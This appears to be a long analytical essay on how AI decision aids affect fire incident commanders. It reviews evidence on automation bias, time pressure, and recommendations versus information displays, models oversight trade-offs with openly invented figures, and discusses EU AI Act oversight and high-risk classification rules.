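Few of these experiments isolate the effect of time pressure. The doctors had about 12 minutes for each case, Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, and everyone in the military study had a deadline. Lyell and colleagues tested interruptions, which are common at a fire, and found no significant effect on automation bias. They also found no effect from giving the students more information to consider.

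More direct evidence suggests that it matters whether time is short before the AI gives its advice or after. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at a problem beforehand. Having enough time after the advice helped them evaluate it and made blind acceptance less common. A commander might therefore benefit from looking at the building before the tablet, and from getting a forecast two minutes before a decision is due instead of 20 seconds. Making up one's mind first is only a partial defence, since Holbrook's participants did so and still changed most of the answers the robot disputed.

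Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with various kinds of AI assistance, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on AI used the assistance differently from people who did not. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that broader reviews from 2025 found more automation bias in time-pressured decisions. However, logic puzzles have little in common with incident command, and van Zyl's one-line summary of the reviews doesn't give the size of the effect.

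Relying more on AI advice under time pressure can be a sound choice rather than a bias, because crews may be at risk while the commander checks it. In the earlier example, the warning had a 60% chance of being right, and withdrawing Division 4 had an expected loss of 16. A perfect, instant check would reduce that loss to 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the check is worth 4 points. If waiting for the answer would expose the crews to more than 4 points of extra risk, the commander should withdraw them without checking.

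At a 20% chance of a breakthrough, the same check was worth 8 points, because the options were closer in value. A commander short of time should therefore check the warnings where the result could easily change the decision, and act without checking where one option is clearly better. The experiments that count only how often people follow wrong advice cannot show whether the checks people skip under pressure were worth making.

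Stress may make checking harder even when there is time for it. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated heart emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but communicated less well, remembered less of the case and got lower ratings overall. A check commanders have practised until routine, such as asking a supervisor to confirm a flat number, might work better under stress than a general intention to be critical of the software.

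### Rejecting correct advice

The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting advice that should have been followed. Suppose the software has given two false warnings of a breakthrough, and the commander dismisses a third that is correct. Division 4 is then in as much danger as if the commander had trusted a false all-clear. Researchers often use the term "algorithm aversion" for a general reluctance to use a machine's advice, but a person can also reject correct advice simply because they are confident in their own answer.

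Stress can contribute to this error too. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule to always favour human judgement over the system's would therefore not have prevented the attack.

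In medicine, the clearest sign of under-reliance comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected good suggestions, or they may have asked poor questions and never received good suggestions. Written cases also suit a language model, because someone has already turned everything relevant into text.

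People's stated distrust of a machine is a poor predictor of whether they will defer to it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found participants sceptical of a robot adviser, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. But Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot that gave random answers in most disagreements about what they had just seen. The tasks differ, and people may accept a machine's memory for symbols but not its ethics. Fire officers who say in interviews that they would never defer to software might still do so during a night-time incident.

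It is hard to establish how often people reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public did so in about 45% of trials. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, which would mean people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer, leaving them nothing to change. Lyell and colleagues provide a more useful figure. Their students overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8% of scenarios, far less often than they made errors after wrong alerts.

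### Training, accountability and prompts to check

Making commanders more suspicious of software will probably reduce commission errors but lead them to reject more correct warnings. A better countermeasure would help them tell good advice from bad. A trial has to measure both kinds of error to show whether a countermeasure has improved commanders' judgment or only made them more suspicious.

Warning people that a system makes errors has had mixed results. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, participants used a dashboard that recommended job applicants. Those who were told about possible system errors checked more of the underlying data than a control group, and participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. But Lyell's students still made many errors even though they knew the alerts could be wrong, and so did Holbrook's participants, whose robot had said it was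 fallible. A warning may lead people to look at more evidence without helping them recognise bad advice.

Reminding people of their responsibility did not increase checking in Kupfer's experiment. According to the same paper's summary of the flight-simulator work, making participants answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias. This may be because those participants had something specific to answer for, while a general reminder doesn't give people anything particular to check. Incident commanders already carry overall responsibility, so an on-screen reminder of it seems unlikely to change much.

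Training works better when it is specific or when people experience a failure. In the flight study that compared crews with individuals, participants taught about automation bias and how to counter it by verifying did better than those only prompted to verify. In process-control experiments, people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. A fire service could copy this by making the map wrong in some exercises without announcing which ones. It would also need exercises in which the map is right and the commander's first impression is wrong, or officers might learn to ignore the map.

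Commanders also need practice without the software. Van Zyl describes a study of doctors who had used AI extensively to find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Their detection rate without AI had fallen from 28% to 22%. If the skill of reading smoke fades in the same way, commanders would gradually lose the ability to notice when a forecast is wrong.

The most promising recent result comes from showing a cue with each recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating, based on the average of ratings from three other language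 models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The score covered cases with correct advice as well as wrong advice, so general distrust alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the trial cannot show which cue caused the effect. The traffic light encouraged doctors to think, but it also gave them new evidence about which recommendations were wrong. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to catch than natural ones, which several models might share. At the apartment fire, three models that read the same faulty transcript could all give "5E" a green light. A cue from a separate source, such as the dispatcher's notes, would be more useful.

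Making checks quicker may help too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. A commander can confirm a location during a pause in radio traffic if one tap plays the original message, but few commanders will manage it in time if they have to search the log.

### The missing experiment with incident commanders

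No published controlled experiment appears to have tested incident commanders using an AI aid that is sometimes wrong. The evidence comes from nurses, doctors, students, cadets and members of the public, most of whom worked alone at a screen. It makes automation bias among commanders likely, but cannot show how often the bias would occur. Commanders might resist it better because they can walk round the building and question crews, but they might also be more vulnerable because they have less time than the doctors studied and a missed cue may disappear within seconds.

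Such an experiment is feasible. Commanders already take part in simulated fires, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a study in which doctors received AI suggestions while they were still talking to a simulated patient. A fireground version could randomly assign commanders to no aid, a correct aid or an aid with one serious error, with more or less time to decide. The error would be a false warning in some scenarios and a missed danger in others. The researchers should record each commander's view before the advice appears, and count both the correct warnings that commanders reject and the false ones they follow.

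Automation bias is hard to test mainly because good software would rarely be wrong. If a product makes a serious error at one incident in 50, a commander would have to run about 50 simulated fires to meet one. Most experiments avoid this by making the aid wrong in a third or half of cases, but participants may then learn to distrust it. Experimenters could instead give each commander several fires with a reliable aid and then a single error, as often happens in real use. Each commander would then make only one critical decision, so the trial would need more people. By the standard formula, it would need about 80 commanders in each of two groups, or 160 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed dangers from 20% to 40%. Wolbers recruited 112 Dutch commanders for his study of paired command, so a trial of this size would probably need several fire services or more than one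 country.

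## Showing information or recommending an action

Klein predicted that incident commanders would ignore software that offered options, or do worse with it. Nobody appears to have tested this on incident commanders, but researchers have compared showing information with recommending an action in a simulated military task, in trauma care and in chess.

### Four outputs from one sensor

Suppose a sensor in the example apartment fire measures 420 °C at the fourth-floor stair while crew 3, one of the four crews in Division 4, works further down the hall. Software could present this to the commander in four ways. One mentions flashover, the moment when almost everything in a hot room ignites at once, which people inside rarely survive.

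| Output | On the screen | What the software has judged | What it leaves to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | "420 °C at the fourth-floor stair" | Nothing beyond the measurement | Whether it matters, what it means and what to do |
| Attention signal | "Check the fourth floor" | That something there needs attention now | What is wrong and what to do |
| Interpretation | "Flashover likely" | What the heat means | Whether the estimate is right, who is in danger and what to do |
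| Recommendation | "Withdraw crew 3" | What the heat means and which action is best | Whether to accept the advice |

In the four stages of automation, the reading is part of gathering information, the attention signal and the interpretation are part of interpreting it, and the recommendation is part of choosing an action. The attention signal is unusual because the software has analysed the data but does not show its conclusion.

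Each output after the reading saves the commander some work but omits some information. To use the reading, the commander has to know whether the sensor is near the ceiling, where 420 °C is less surprising, or near the floor. The commander doesn't need to know this to follow the recommendation, but the recommendation omits that the hot stair may be crew 3's way out. A commander who relayed the order unchanged could send the crew into the heat. The evacuation group may also be relying on crew 3 to protect the landing while it brings the woman down from 5C.

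### When the aid is wrong or stops working

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared information with recommendations in a simulated command task, in which 18 people decided which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others ranked or selected options, and the most directive named a single best choice. The aids were either 80% or 60% reliable.

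When the advice was right, people decided faster than they did without help. When an aid that was 80% reliable gave wrong advice, accuracy fell further if it had recommended an action than if it had only organised information. At 60% reliability, both kinds of aid lowered accuracy when they were wrong. One plausible reason is that people had good grounds to trust the more reliable aid, and those who saw only its recommendation had less chance of noticing its errors. The experiment supports showing information rather than recommending an action when software is good but imperfect. It also suggests that poor information can do harm even when a person makes the decision.

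Air traffic controllers had similar trouble with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but did significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. The misleading prediction in Ohio State's nursing study was also an interpretation, not a recommendation. A fire service that buys a display with no recommendations still has to find out how often the display is wrong.

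In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work or did more within a stage. The original papers seldom reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no relationship.

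| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve performance in normal running and worsen it after a failure. The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared aids for understanding a situation with aids for choosing an action, where the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 in normal running and −0.90 when people took over after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a system starts choosing actions for them, possibly because making the choice themselves keeps them aware of the situation.

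The figure of −0.90 is less conclusive than it looks, because only two of the six experiments behind it appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the Berlin research group that two of the meta-analysis's authors belonged to. Rankings also show the direction of an effect but not its size, so the loss after a failure could be large or small compared with the routine gain. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students.

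A "breakdown" in the meta-analysis means that the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. At the apartment fire, this would be like the tablet losing its connection. A wrong recommendation that stays on the screen is a different problem. In the meta-analysis, failures to notice such errors counted as signs of poor situation awareness. For situation awareness, the average correlation was weaker, and four of the 11 experiments found no effect.

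Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for selecting the 18 experiments reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so the behaviour of complex systems has to be studied where it occurs. A burning building with 12 crews inside is surely a complex system, so their objection is a good reason not to take a design rule directly from the meta-analysis. A fire chief who has to choose a product this year can still use the meta-analysis to decide what to test. A trial should include incidents where the software gives bad advice and others where it stops working.

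### Recommendations in trauma care

The closest published comparison to incident command is the treatment of badly injured children. As at a fire, the team leader stands back, listens to spoken reports and has to act before all the facts are known. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) first asked physicians at a children's hospital in Washington what they wanted from an AI display. Of the 19 who answered, 17 wanted recommended treatments, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need one, and only three wanted to know how well the system performed. In later interviews, another doctor explained the problem with a display that interprets the data but doesn't recommend an action. Shown "medium risk", the doctor would wonder, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

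The researchers then ran an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, from six health systems. Twenty-two were residents or fellows (doctors still in training). Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real patients. In each case, a recording gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The recordings averaged 91 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after each one ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or certain other procedures. Only the first two decisions counted towards the results.

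In three cases, participants had no AI help. In another three, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk level and a recommendation for each of the two treatments after the recording ended. The researchers controlled the output, and nine of each participant's 12 recommendations were right. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

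One participant had trouble with the videos, so the analysis covers 34 people and 816 decisions. Mastrianni and colleagues report accuracy separately for final answers that people gave during the recording and after it:

| Help | Decisions | Right, if answered during the recording | Right, if answered after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 204 | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 408 | 64% | 68% |

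After statistical adjustment, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone did not make a significant difference compared with no help (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was not significant either (1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the experiment leaves open whether adding recommendations improved decisions.

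How often participants changed their answers adds to the doubt. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation in 16 of the 408 decisions (4%), but accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher than with no help. Some people gave their first answer only after seeing the recommendation, which may account for part of the difference. But people who answered during the recording, before any recommendation appeared, were also more accurate in this condition. Chance may have contributed, or people may have listened more carefully because they expected to compare their answer with the system's.

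These clinicians showed little sign of automation bias. When they had already chosen the right answer and then saw a wrong recommendation, they abandoned their answer in two of 31 cases. When they had chosen a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they changed their answer in only 15 of 66 cases. In this experiment, ignoring good advice led to more wrong answers than following bad advice. Participants were trained for these decisions and had usually chosen an answer before the advice arrived, which earlier research suggests makes people less willing to accept it.

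Neither display made people significantly faster or slower. About half of all first answers came after the vital signs but before the examination findings, so a recommendation at the end of the recording could not save time on those. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, early advice can stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment but is based on less information, while late advice is better informed but may arrive after the team has committed itself. A recommendation to withdraw crew 3 has the same problem, since the best-informed version might come after the stair has become impassable.

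Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician said conflicting advice "made me step back and consider why the AI was recommending something", while a surgeon found it "discomfiting". A junior surgeon was afraid to go against a system that had presumably learned from the best practice, and others worried about the legal consequences of overruling it. Even so, participants as a group preferred the display with recommendations to having no help.

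They were much less suspicious of the information display, which one surgeon expected to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues think this trust is risky because a summary can mislead by emphasising the wrong finding. The researchers suggest that displays should also show what information is missing. On the fireground, for example, a display could show that nobody has heard from crew 3 for four minutes.

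The results fit only half of Klein's prediction. A third of the participants ignored the recommendations, but the group did not perform worse with them. Mastrianni and colleagues tested individuals at a computer rather than teams around a patient, so the experiment can't show what happens when a commander accepts a recommendation and a division supervisor objects to it.

### Attention and action signals in chess

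The trauma experiment treated each decision separately, but a commander who withdraws crew 3 must then decide who will protect the landing. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 working paper, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied how advice affects later decisions. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played complete games under three conditions. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at some critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked the same moments as critical without suggesting a move (an attention signal). In the rest, players had no help.

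Action signals improved the critical move more than attention signals did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over their moves. Players given attention signals also played better on the moves that followed. Players did better with either kind of signal than with no help. Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals reduced players' effort and left them unprepared for the position they reached. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes a player who "got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating".

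Laziness may not fully explain why the players in the experiment struggled. The engine's best move may also have led to positions that only an engine would handle well. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong model's best action is chosen assuming perfect follow-up, which people may not deliver. An action's value is its immediate result plus the expected value of what comes next, which depends on who makes the later decisions. They show that an adviser that can intervene only once should recommend the action that works best given how the person is likely to continue.

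The same problem arises with escape routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew in smoke could leave through a nearby unmarked door or go back along its hose. Following the hose gives them an 85% chance of getting out safely. Trying for the door gives them a 95% chance if they find it and 40% if they miss it. Software that assumed they would find the door would recommend it. But if crews find such doors only 60% of the time, their chance by that route is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 73%, so the hose is the better advice.

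Like incident commanders, chess players make a series of linked decisions, usually under time pressure, and experienced players recognise familiar patterns. But *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) observes that few fields match chess in combining fixed rules, mature human expertise, machines that surpass people and decisions that outsiders can check. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board and can think while the position stays the same, a commander sees only part of a building and depends on crews to carry out each order. No software is known to judge fires better than experienced officers.

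These differences mostly make the chess result a favourable test for recommendations. The advice was almost perfect and still made later moves worse, so weaker advice at a fire should be less attractive. The urgency of a fire, however, favours recommendations, because attention signals help only someone who has time to look and think. The chess result is best taken as evidence that a trial should keep following commanders after they receive advice. A study that stopped when crew 3 withdrew would miss any later confusion about the landing.

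### When a recommendation is worth having

The best argument for recommendations is that commanders can act on them faster than on a bare reading. Suppose flashover is 60 seconds away and crew 3 needs 35 seconds to reach safety. The commander then has 25 seconds to decide and get the order through. If that takes 40 seconds with a bare reading and 10 with a recommendation, the crew gets out in time only if the commander has the recommendation. If flashover is two minutes away, both are fast enough, and the commander can use the extra time to ask crew 3 which way it would leave. The time saved therefore matters only in a fairly narrow window, but in that window it can save firefighters' lives.

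Some evidence suggests that seeing an AI's recommendation early saves time but can anchor people to a wrong answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making an initial decision. In another experiment, by Rastogi and colleagues, people who first saw a wrong prediction were less likely to adjust far enough away from it when they had little time. The participants in these experiments were not experts.

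The case for showing information instead of recommending an action is weaker for inexperienced commanders. In the chess study, attention signals gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, but less experienced players gained less from them and often needed explicit advice. Similarly, telling a commander to check the fourth floor is of little use if they don't know what to look for.

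But people who need advice most may not take it. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker player. Good advice didn't narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players, partly because sticking to their own first answers hurt weaker players' results more. A newly promoted commander might likewise reject good advice from software. Recommendations could also slow that commander's development if they replace practice in reading a fire, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to show this.

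The main argument against recommendations is that they can weaken independent judgement. A commander who works out from the temperature that flashover is likely can notice when the estimate conflicts with the smoke. One who starts from "withdraw crew 3" can easily skip that step, and is then less prepared for the next decision and for a software failure. The experiments by Rovira's group and the meta-analysis support this concern, but it doesn't always apply. In the trauma experiment, experts who had already formed a view rarely gave up a right answer. Asking commanders for their own view first may preserve their judgement, but it takes up some of the seconds that recommendations are supposed to save.

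How reliable a recommendation has to be depends on what it recommends. With the scores invented earlier for Division 4, withdrawing was the better choice whenever the chance of a breakthrough exceeded one in nine. Advice to withdraw would be worth following even if a breakthrough followed only 20% of the time, but advice to stay would have to be right more than about 89% of the time. The same software could be reliable enough to recommend withdrawing and far too unreliable to recommend staying, so a commander would learn very little from a vendor's overall accuracy figure.

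This asymmetry depends on whether people can undo the action. A crew that withdraws unnecessarily loses some ground but can usually go back in, whereas nobody can reverse a decision to leave it in a room that flashes over. But withdrawal is not always the cautious option. If crew 3 is protecting the only stair for the woman in 5C, pulling it out could be fatal to her. Suppose this raises the score for an unnecessary withdrawal from 10 to 80 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The commander should then withdraw the crew only if the chance of a breakthrough is above 50%. Software without information about the woman would still recommend withdrawal at a 12% chance.

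Recommendations therefore suit a few urgent, reversible actions for which a service has measured the software's reliability and the software has the facts that could change the answer. An order to leave a room is a reasonable candidate, particularly when it goes directly to the crew, who have no free hands and almost no time to interpret a temperature. The choice between rescuing residents and holding back the fire is poorly suited to a recommendation because it depends on values, other crews and information that only a supervisor may have. For decisions like that, an attention signal or an interpretation with its evidence is more useful, if the commander has time to look.

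When the commander has a little time, software could help them decide whether to wait for more information. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing how likely a missing piece of information is to change the recommendation, how long it will take to get, and how the situation may worsen in the meantime. Their example was a brain scan, but they think the idea may also apply to firefighting. For crew 3, the display might read: "Withdraw by the rear stair. The drone will pass the fourth floor in 20 seconds and could change this advice." A commander who knows that the crew has two minutes could wait for the drone, but could give the order at once if the crew has only 40 seconds.

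## What effective human oversight requires at an incident

Software that recommends withdrawing Division 4 usually leaves the last step to the commander, who accepts or rejects the advice. A common argument treats this step as enough:

1. The commander approves every action before anyone carries it out.
2. Approval lets the commander catch the system's errors.
3. The system is therefore under human oversight.

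A fire service can easily show that the first premise is true, but the second is much harder to show because approval catches errors only if commanders approve wrong recommendations less often than right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that software makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. A commander who approves 98% of them, right or wrong, will let nearly all ten errors through, and each approval will be recorded as a human decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a complaint that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

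TracPlus' *AI Makes the Call. Who Answers For It?* (2026) makes the same distinction between deciding and ratifying. Under its test, a person who approves a recommendation is only ratifying it if the software can't convey the basis for it in the time available. This is a good test, although TracPlus has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells flight-tracking and data systems to aerial firefighting agencies.

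### Four requirements

For approval to catch errors, a commander needs an independent source of information, enough time, the competence to judge, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

An independent source is one that could contradict the software when the software is wrong. At the invented apartment fire, a firefighter looking down the fourth-floor hall is independent of the temperature sensor there, but a second tablet showing the same sensor's readings is not. TracPlus warns that heat, vibration and poor connections degrade aircraft sensors over a fire season, while the software that uses their data keeps producing equally confident output. It suggests asking vendors to demonstrate what their system displays when it is uncertain and when its data are bad. A fire service could request this demonstration for any product, including those from TracPlus.

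Effective oversight requires time because checking is one of the first things people drop when they are rushed. Drummond, Bearman and colleagues explain in *The Handbook of Decision Making in Incident and Emergency Management* that reviewing a decision takes mental effort, which people under time pressure spend on coordinating actions instead. Some systems make this worse by acting unless someone stops them. With such a system, a commander who spends 30 seconds on the radio could "approve" a withdrawal without seeing the message.

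Officers need enough knowledge of the type of incident to judge the AI's output. An officer who reads house fires well may be unable to judge a forecast for a burning battery store. In *AI can support the fire service — but only if safety leads*, Johnson and Marshall worry most about younger officers, who are often comfortable with the technology but have less experience to help them recognize when an answer is out of date or too simple. Both work for UL Solutions, a certification company, and they offer this as professional opinion.

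Commanders need to feel free to reject a system's advice, as well as having the means to do so. Some of the surgeons and physicians in the trauma experiment feared the legal consequences of overruling the system, although nothing prevented them from doing so. Drummond and colleagues list deference to authority among the common biases in emergency management, and commanders may show some of that deference to a system that their chief has chosen and praised. Paperwork can also discourage them from rejecting advice if the service requires a written reason only when they do, because accepting the advice is then easier.

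A gap in any one of the four can make the check fail. If each were present at 90% of incidents, independently of the others, all four would be present at only 66% (0.9⁴). In practice they probably tend to fail together, since a fast-moving fire leaves less time and fills the hall with smoke that blocks the view.

### A time budget for the apartment fire

All the figures in this example are invented. The software warns that fire will break through to the fourth floor in 120 seconds and recommends withdrawing Division 4, whose crews need 60 seconds to get out. Any check therefore has to finish within:

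120 − 60 = 60 seconds

Looking through a helmet camera on the fourth floor takes 40 seconds, which leaves the crews enough time for a 60-second withdrawal. A radio check would leave them only 30 seconds, because it takes 90 seconds for the supervisor to reach a crew leader and for the crew leader to look and reply.

The camera check leaves less spare time than it seems to. Drummond and colleagues cite advice from Australia's National Emergency Management Agency to spend no more than a third of the available time on analysis and planning. That advice concerns strategic planning for large emergencies, but here it would allow 40 seconds, and the camera check would use all of them.

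The 120 seconds is also only a forecast. Suppose that, if the warning is right, the fire is equally likely to break through at any moment between 90 and 150 seconds. A commander who checks the camera first gets the crews out after 100 seconds, so a real breakthrough would catch them one time in six. Call this chance d, and let p be the chance that the warning is right.

With the scores used earlier for Division 4, an unnecessary withdrawal costs 10 points, which checking first avoids. But if the warning is right and the delay catches the crews, the loss is 100 points instead of 20, or 80 more. Assuming that the check always gives the right answer, it is better to check first when:

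(1 − p) × 10 > p × d × 80, which simplifies to p < 1 / (1 + 8d)

When d is 1/6, the commander should check first if such warnings are right less than about 43% of the time, and withdraw the crews at once if they are right more often. If reading the warning and passing on the order take another 20 seconds, d rises to 1/2 and the threshold falls to 20%. For the radio check, d is 1 and the threshold is one in nine, or about 11%. This is also the point at which withdrawing becomes better than staying, because a check that finishes too late has the same result as leaving the crews where they are.

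This gives three policies, using the original figures without the extra 20 seconds:

| Policy | Camera available | Camera unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, then approve or refuse | Warning right less than 43% of the time | Never |
| Withdraw under a pre-agreed rule and verify afterwards | Warning right more than 43% of the time | Warning right more than 11% of the time |
| Do not withdraw on an unverified warning | Never, because the commander can check | Warning right less than 11% of the time |

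Under the second policy, the supervisor makes the radio check while the crews are leaving and can send them back if the warning was false. Under the third, the commander does not treat the warning as a reason to withdraw but still looks for other signs of a breakthrough.

The thresholds change if withdrawal endangers someone else. A needless withdrawal that leaves the woman in 5C without a protected stair was scored at 80 earlier. With that score, the camera check is worth making unless the warning is right more than about 86% of the time. Without the camera, withdrawing is the better choice if the warning is right more than 50% of the time, as before.

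These calculations could be undermined if a camera shows a clear hall while fire spreads above the ceiling, which would make checking first less attractive. They also require the service to know p for that type of warning, preferably from its own records, because a commander can't estimate it during the fire.

With a pre-agreed rule, people make most of the judgements before the incident, when they have time. But people may then follow the rule when it no longer fits. Drummond and colleagues describe the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, where the official inquiry found that keeping to the policy of telling residents to stay put had contributed to multiple deaths. The inquiry approved of a senior officer's later decision to abandon the policy. A withdrawal rule therefore needs stated exceptions, such as for crews protecting an escape route, and commanders need to be free to break it.

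### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which legal texts rarely name. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording.

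These duties deal fairly well with competence and formal authority. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require an independent source or a minimum time for checking. But it requires oversight measures to suit the context of use, so a regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system that never leaves time for a check. The duty to stop safely also needs some thought at a fire, because a commander who switches off the map could lose track of the crews unless someone has kept a separate record of their positions.

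Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy by itself. The medical students followed wrong alerts despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that responsibility for reducing the bias is split unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The split matters because a provider can add a warning to the manual, but only the fire service can run drills or put an aide beside the commander.

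Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. One entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for dispatching them. It also covers AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency. TracPlus describes the Act as covering AI in "emergency dispatch and first response", which is broader than the entry.

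In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), the European Commission considers a tool much like the situational picture at the apartment fire. The tool combines responders' reports with data from drones, robots and other sensors to show an on-site commander where casualties are and details such as their body temperature. The Commission thinks the tool falls under the entry because it is linked to patient triage, but exempts it because it only organises existing facts and does not rank the casualties.

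So the answer depends on what the picture does:

| System | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| On-site picture that organises facts about casualties | Within the entry, but exempt |
| Software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside the entry |
| Call-taking assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| General forecast of wildfire spread | Outside the entry |
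| Wildfire system that also dispatches crews or clearly recommends where staff should go | High-risk |

A picture that ranked trapped or injured residents by urgency would probably lose the exemption. "Withdraw crew 3" is harder to classify because it resembles the wildfire system's staffing advice but moves a crew already at the scene, and the entry refers to dispatching. A map of temperatures and crew positions with no link to casualties or dispatch might fall outside the entry.

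The exemption leaves a gap for information gating. A display could contain only facts and still mislead the commander by omitting the hot window. Its supplier could argue that it merely organises information, but choosing what to omit means judging what is important. The example in the guidelines doesn't settle whether such a display is exempt.

A vendor can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding an approval button. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so it doesn't affect the classification. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so providing it can't exempt them.

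Annex III also covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers, so it could apply to firefighters' body-worn sensors. The draft guidelines exclude systems used only for medical and safety reasons. A heart-rate alarm would therefore fall outside that entry, but the same AI system could be covered if a fire service also used it to rate firefighters' performance.

The guidelines are a draft, and the Commission notes in the accompanying *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties are not yet in force. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the deadline for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems can be exempt until their design changes significantly, but datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification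 of High-Risk AI Systems* that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most fire services are public authorities, so that date could matter more to them than to private users.

### Guidance in Britain, the United States and Australia

British fire services have no dedicated national standard for AI. The Fire Standards Board (2026) lists AI among the emerging topics it may consider for new standards in 2026–27. Under its existing data standard, services should present data in a way that is meaningful to the intended audience. That is relevant to filtering, but the standard includes no test for it. techUK's *Event round up* (2026) describes a workshop in May at which the National Fire Chiefs Council was still exploring uses of AI. One idea was a live national store of evacuation plans for residents who need help to leave. With it, the commander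 could have known about the woman in 5C before she called.

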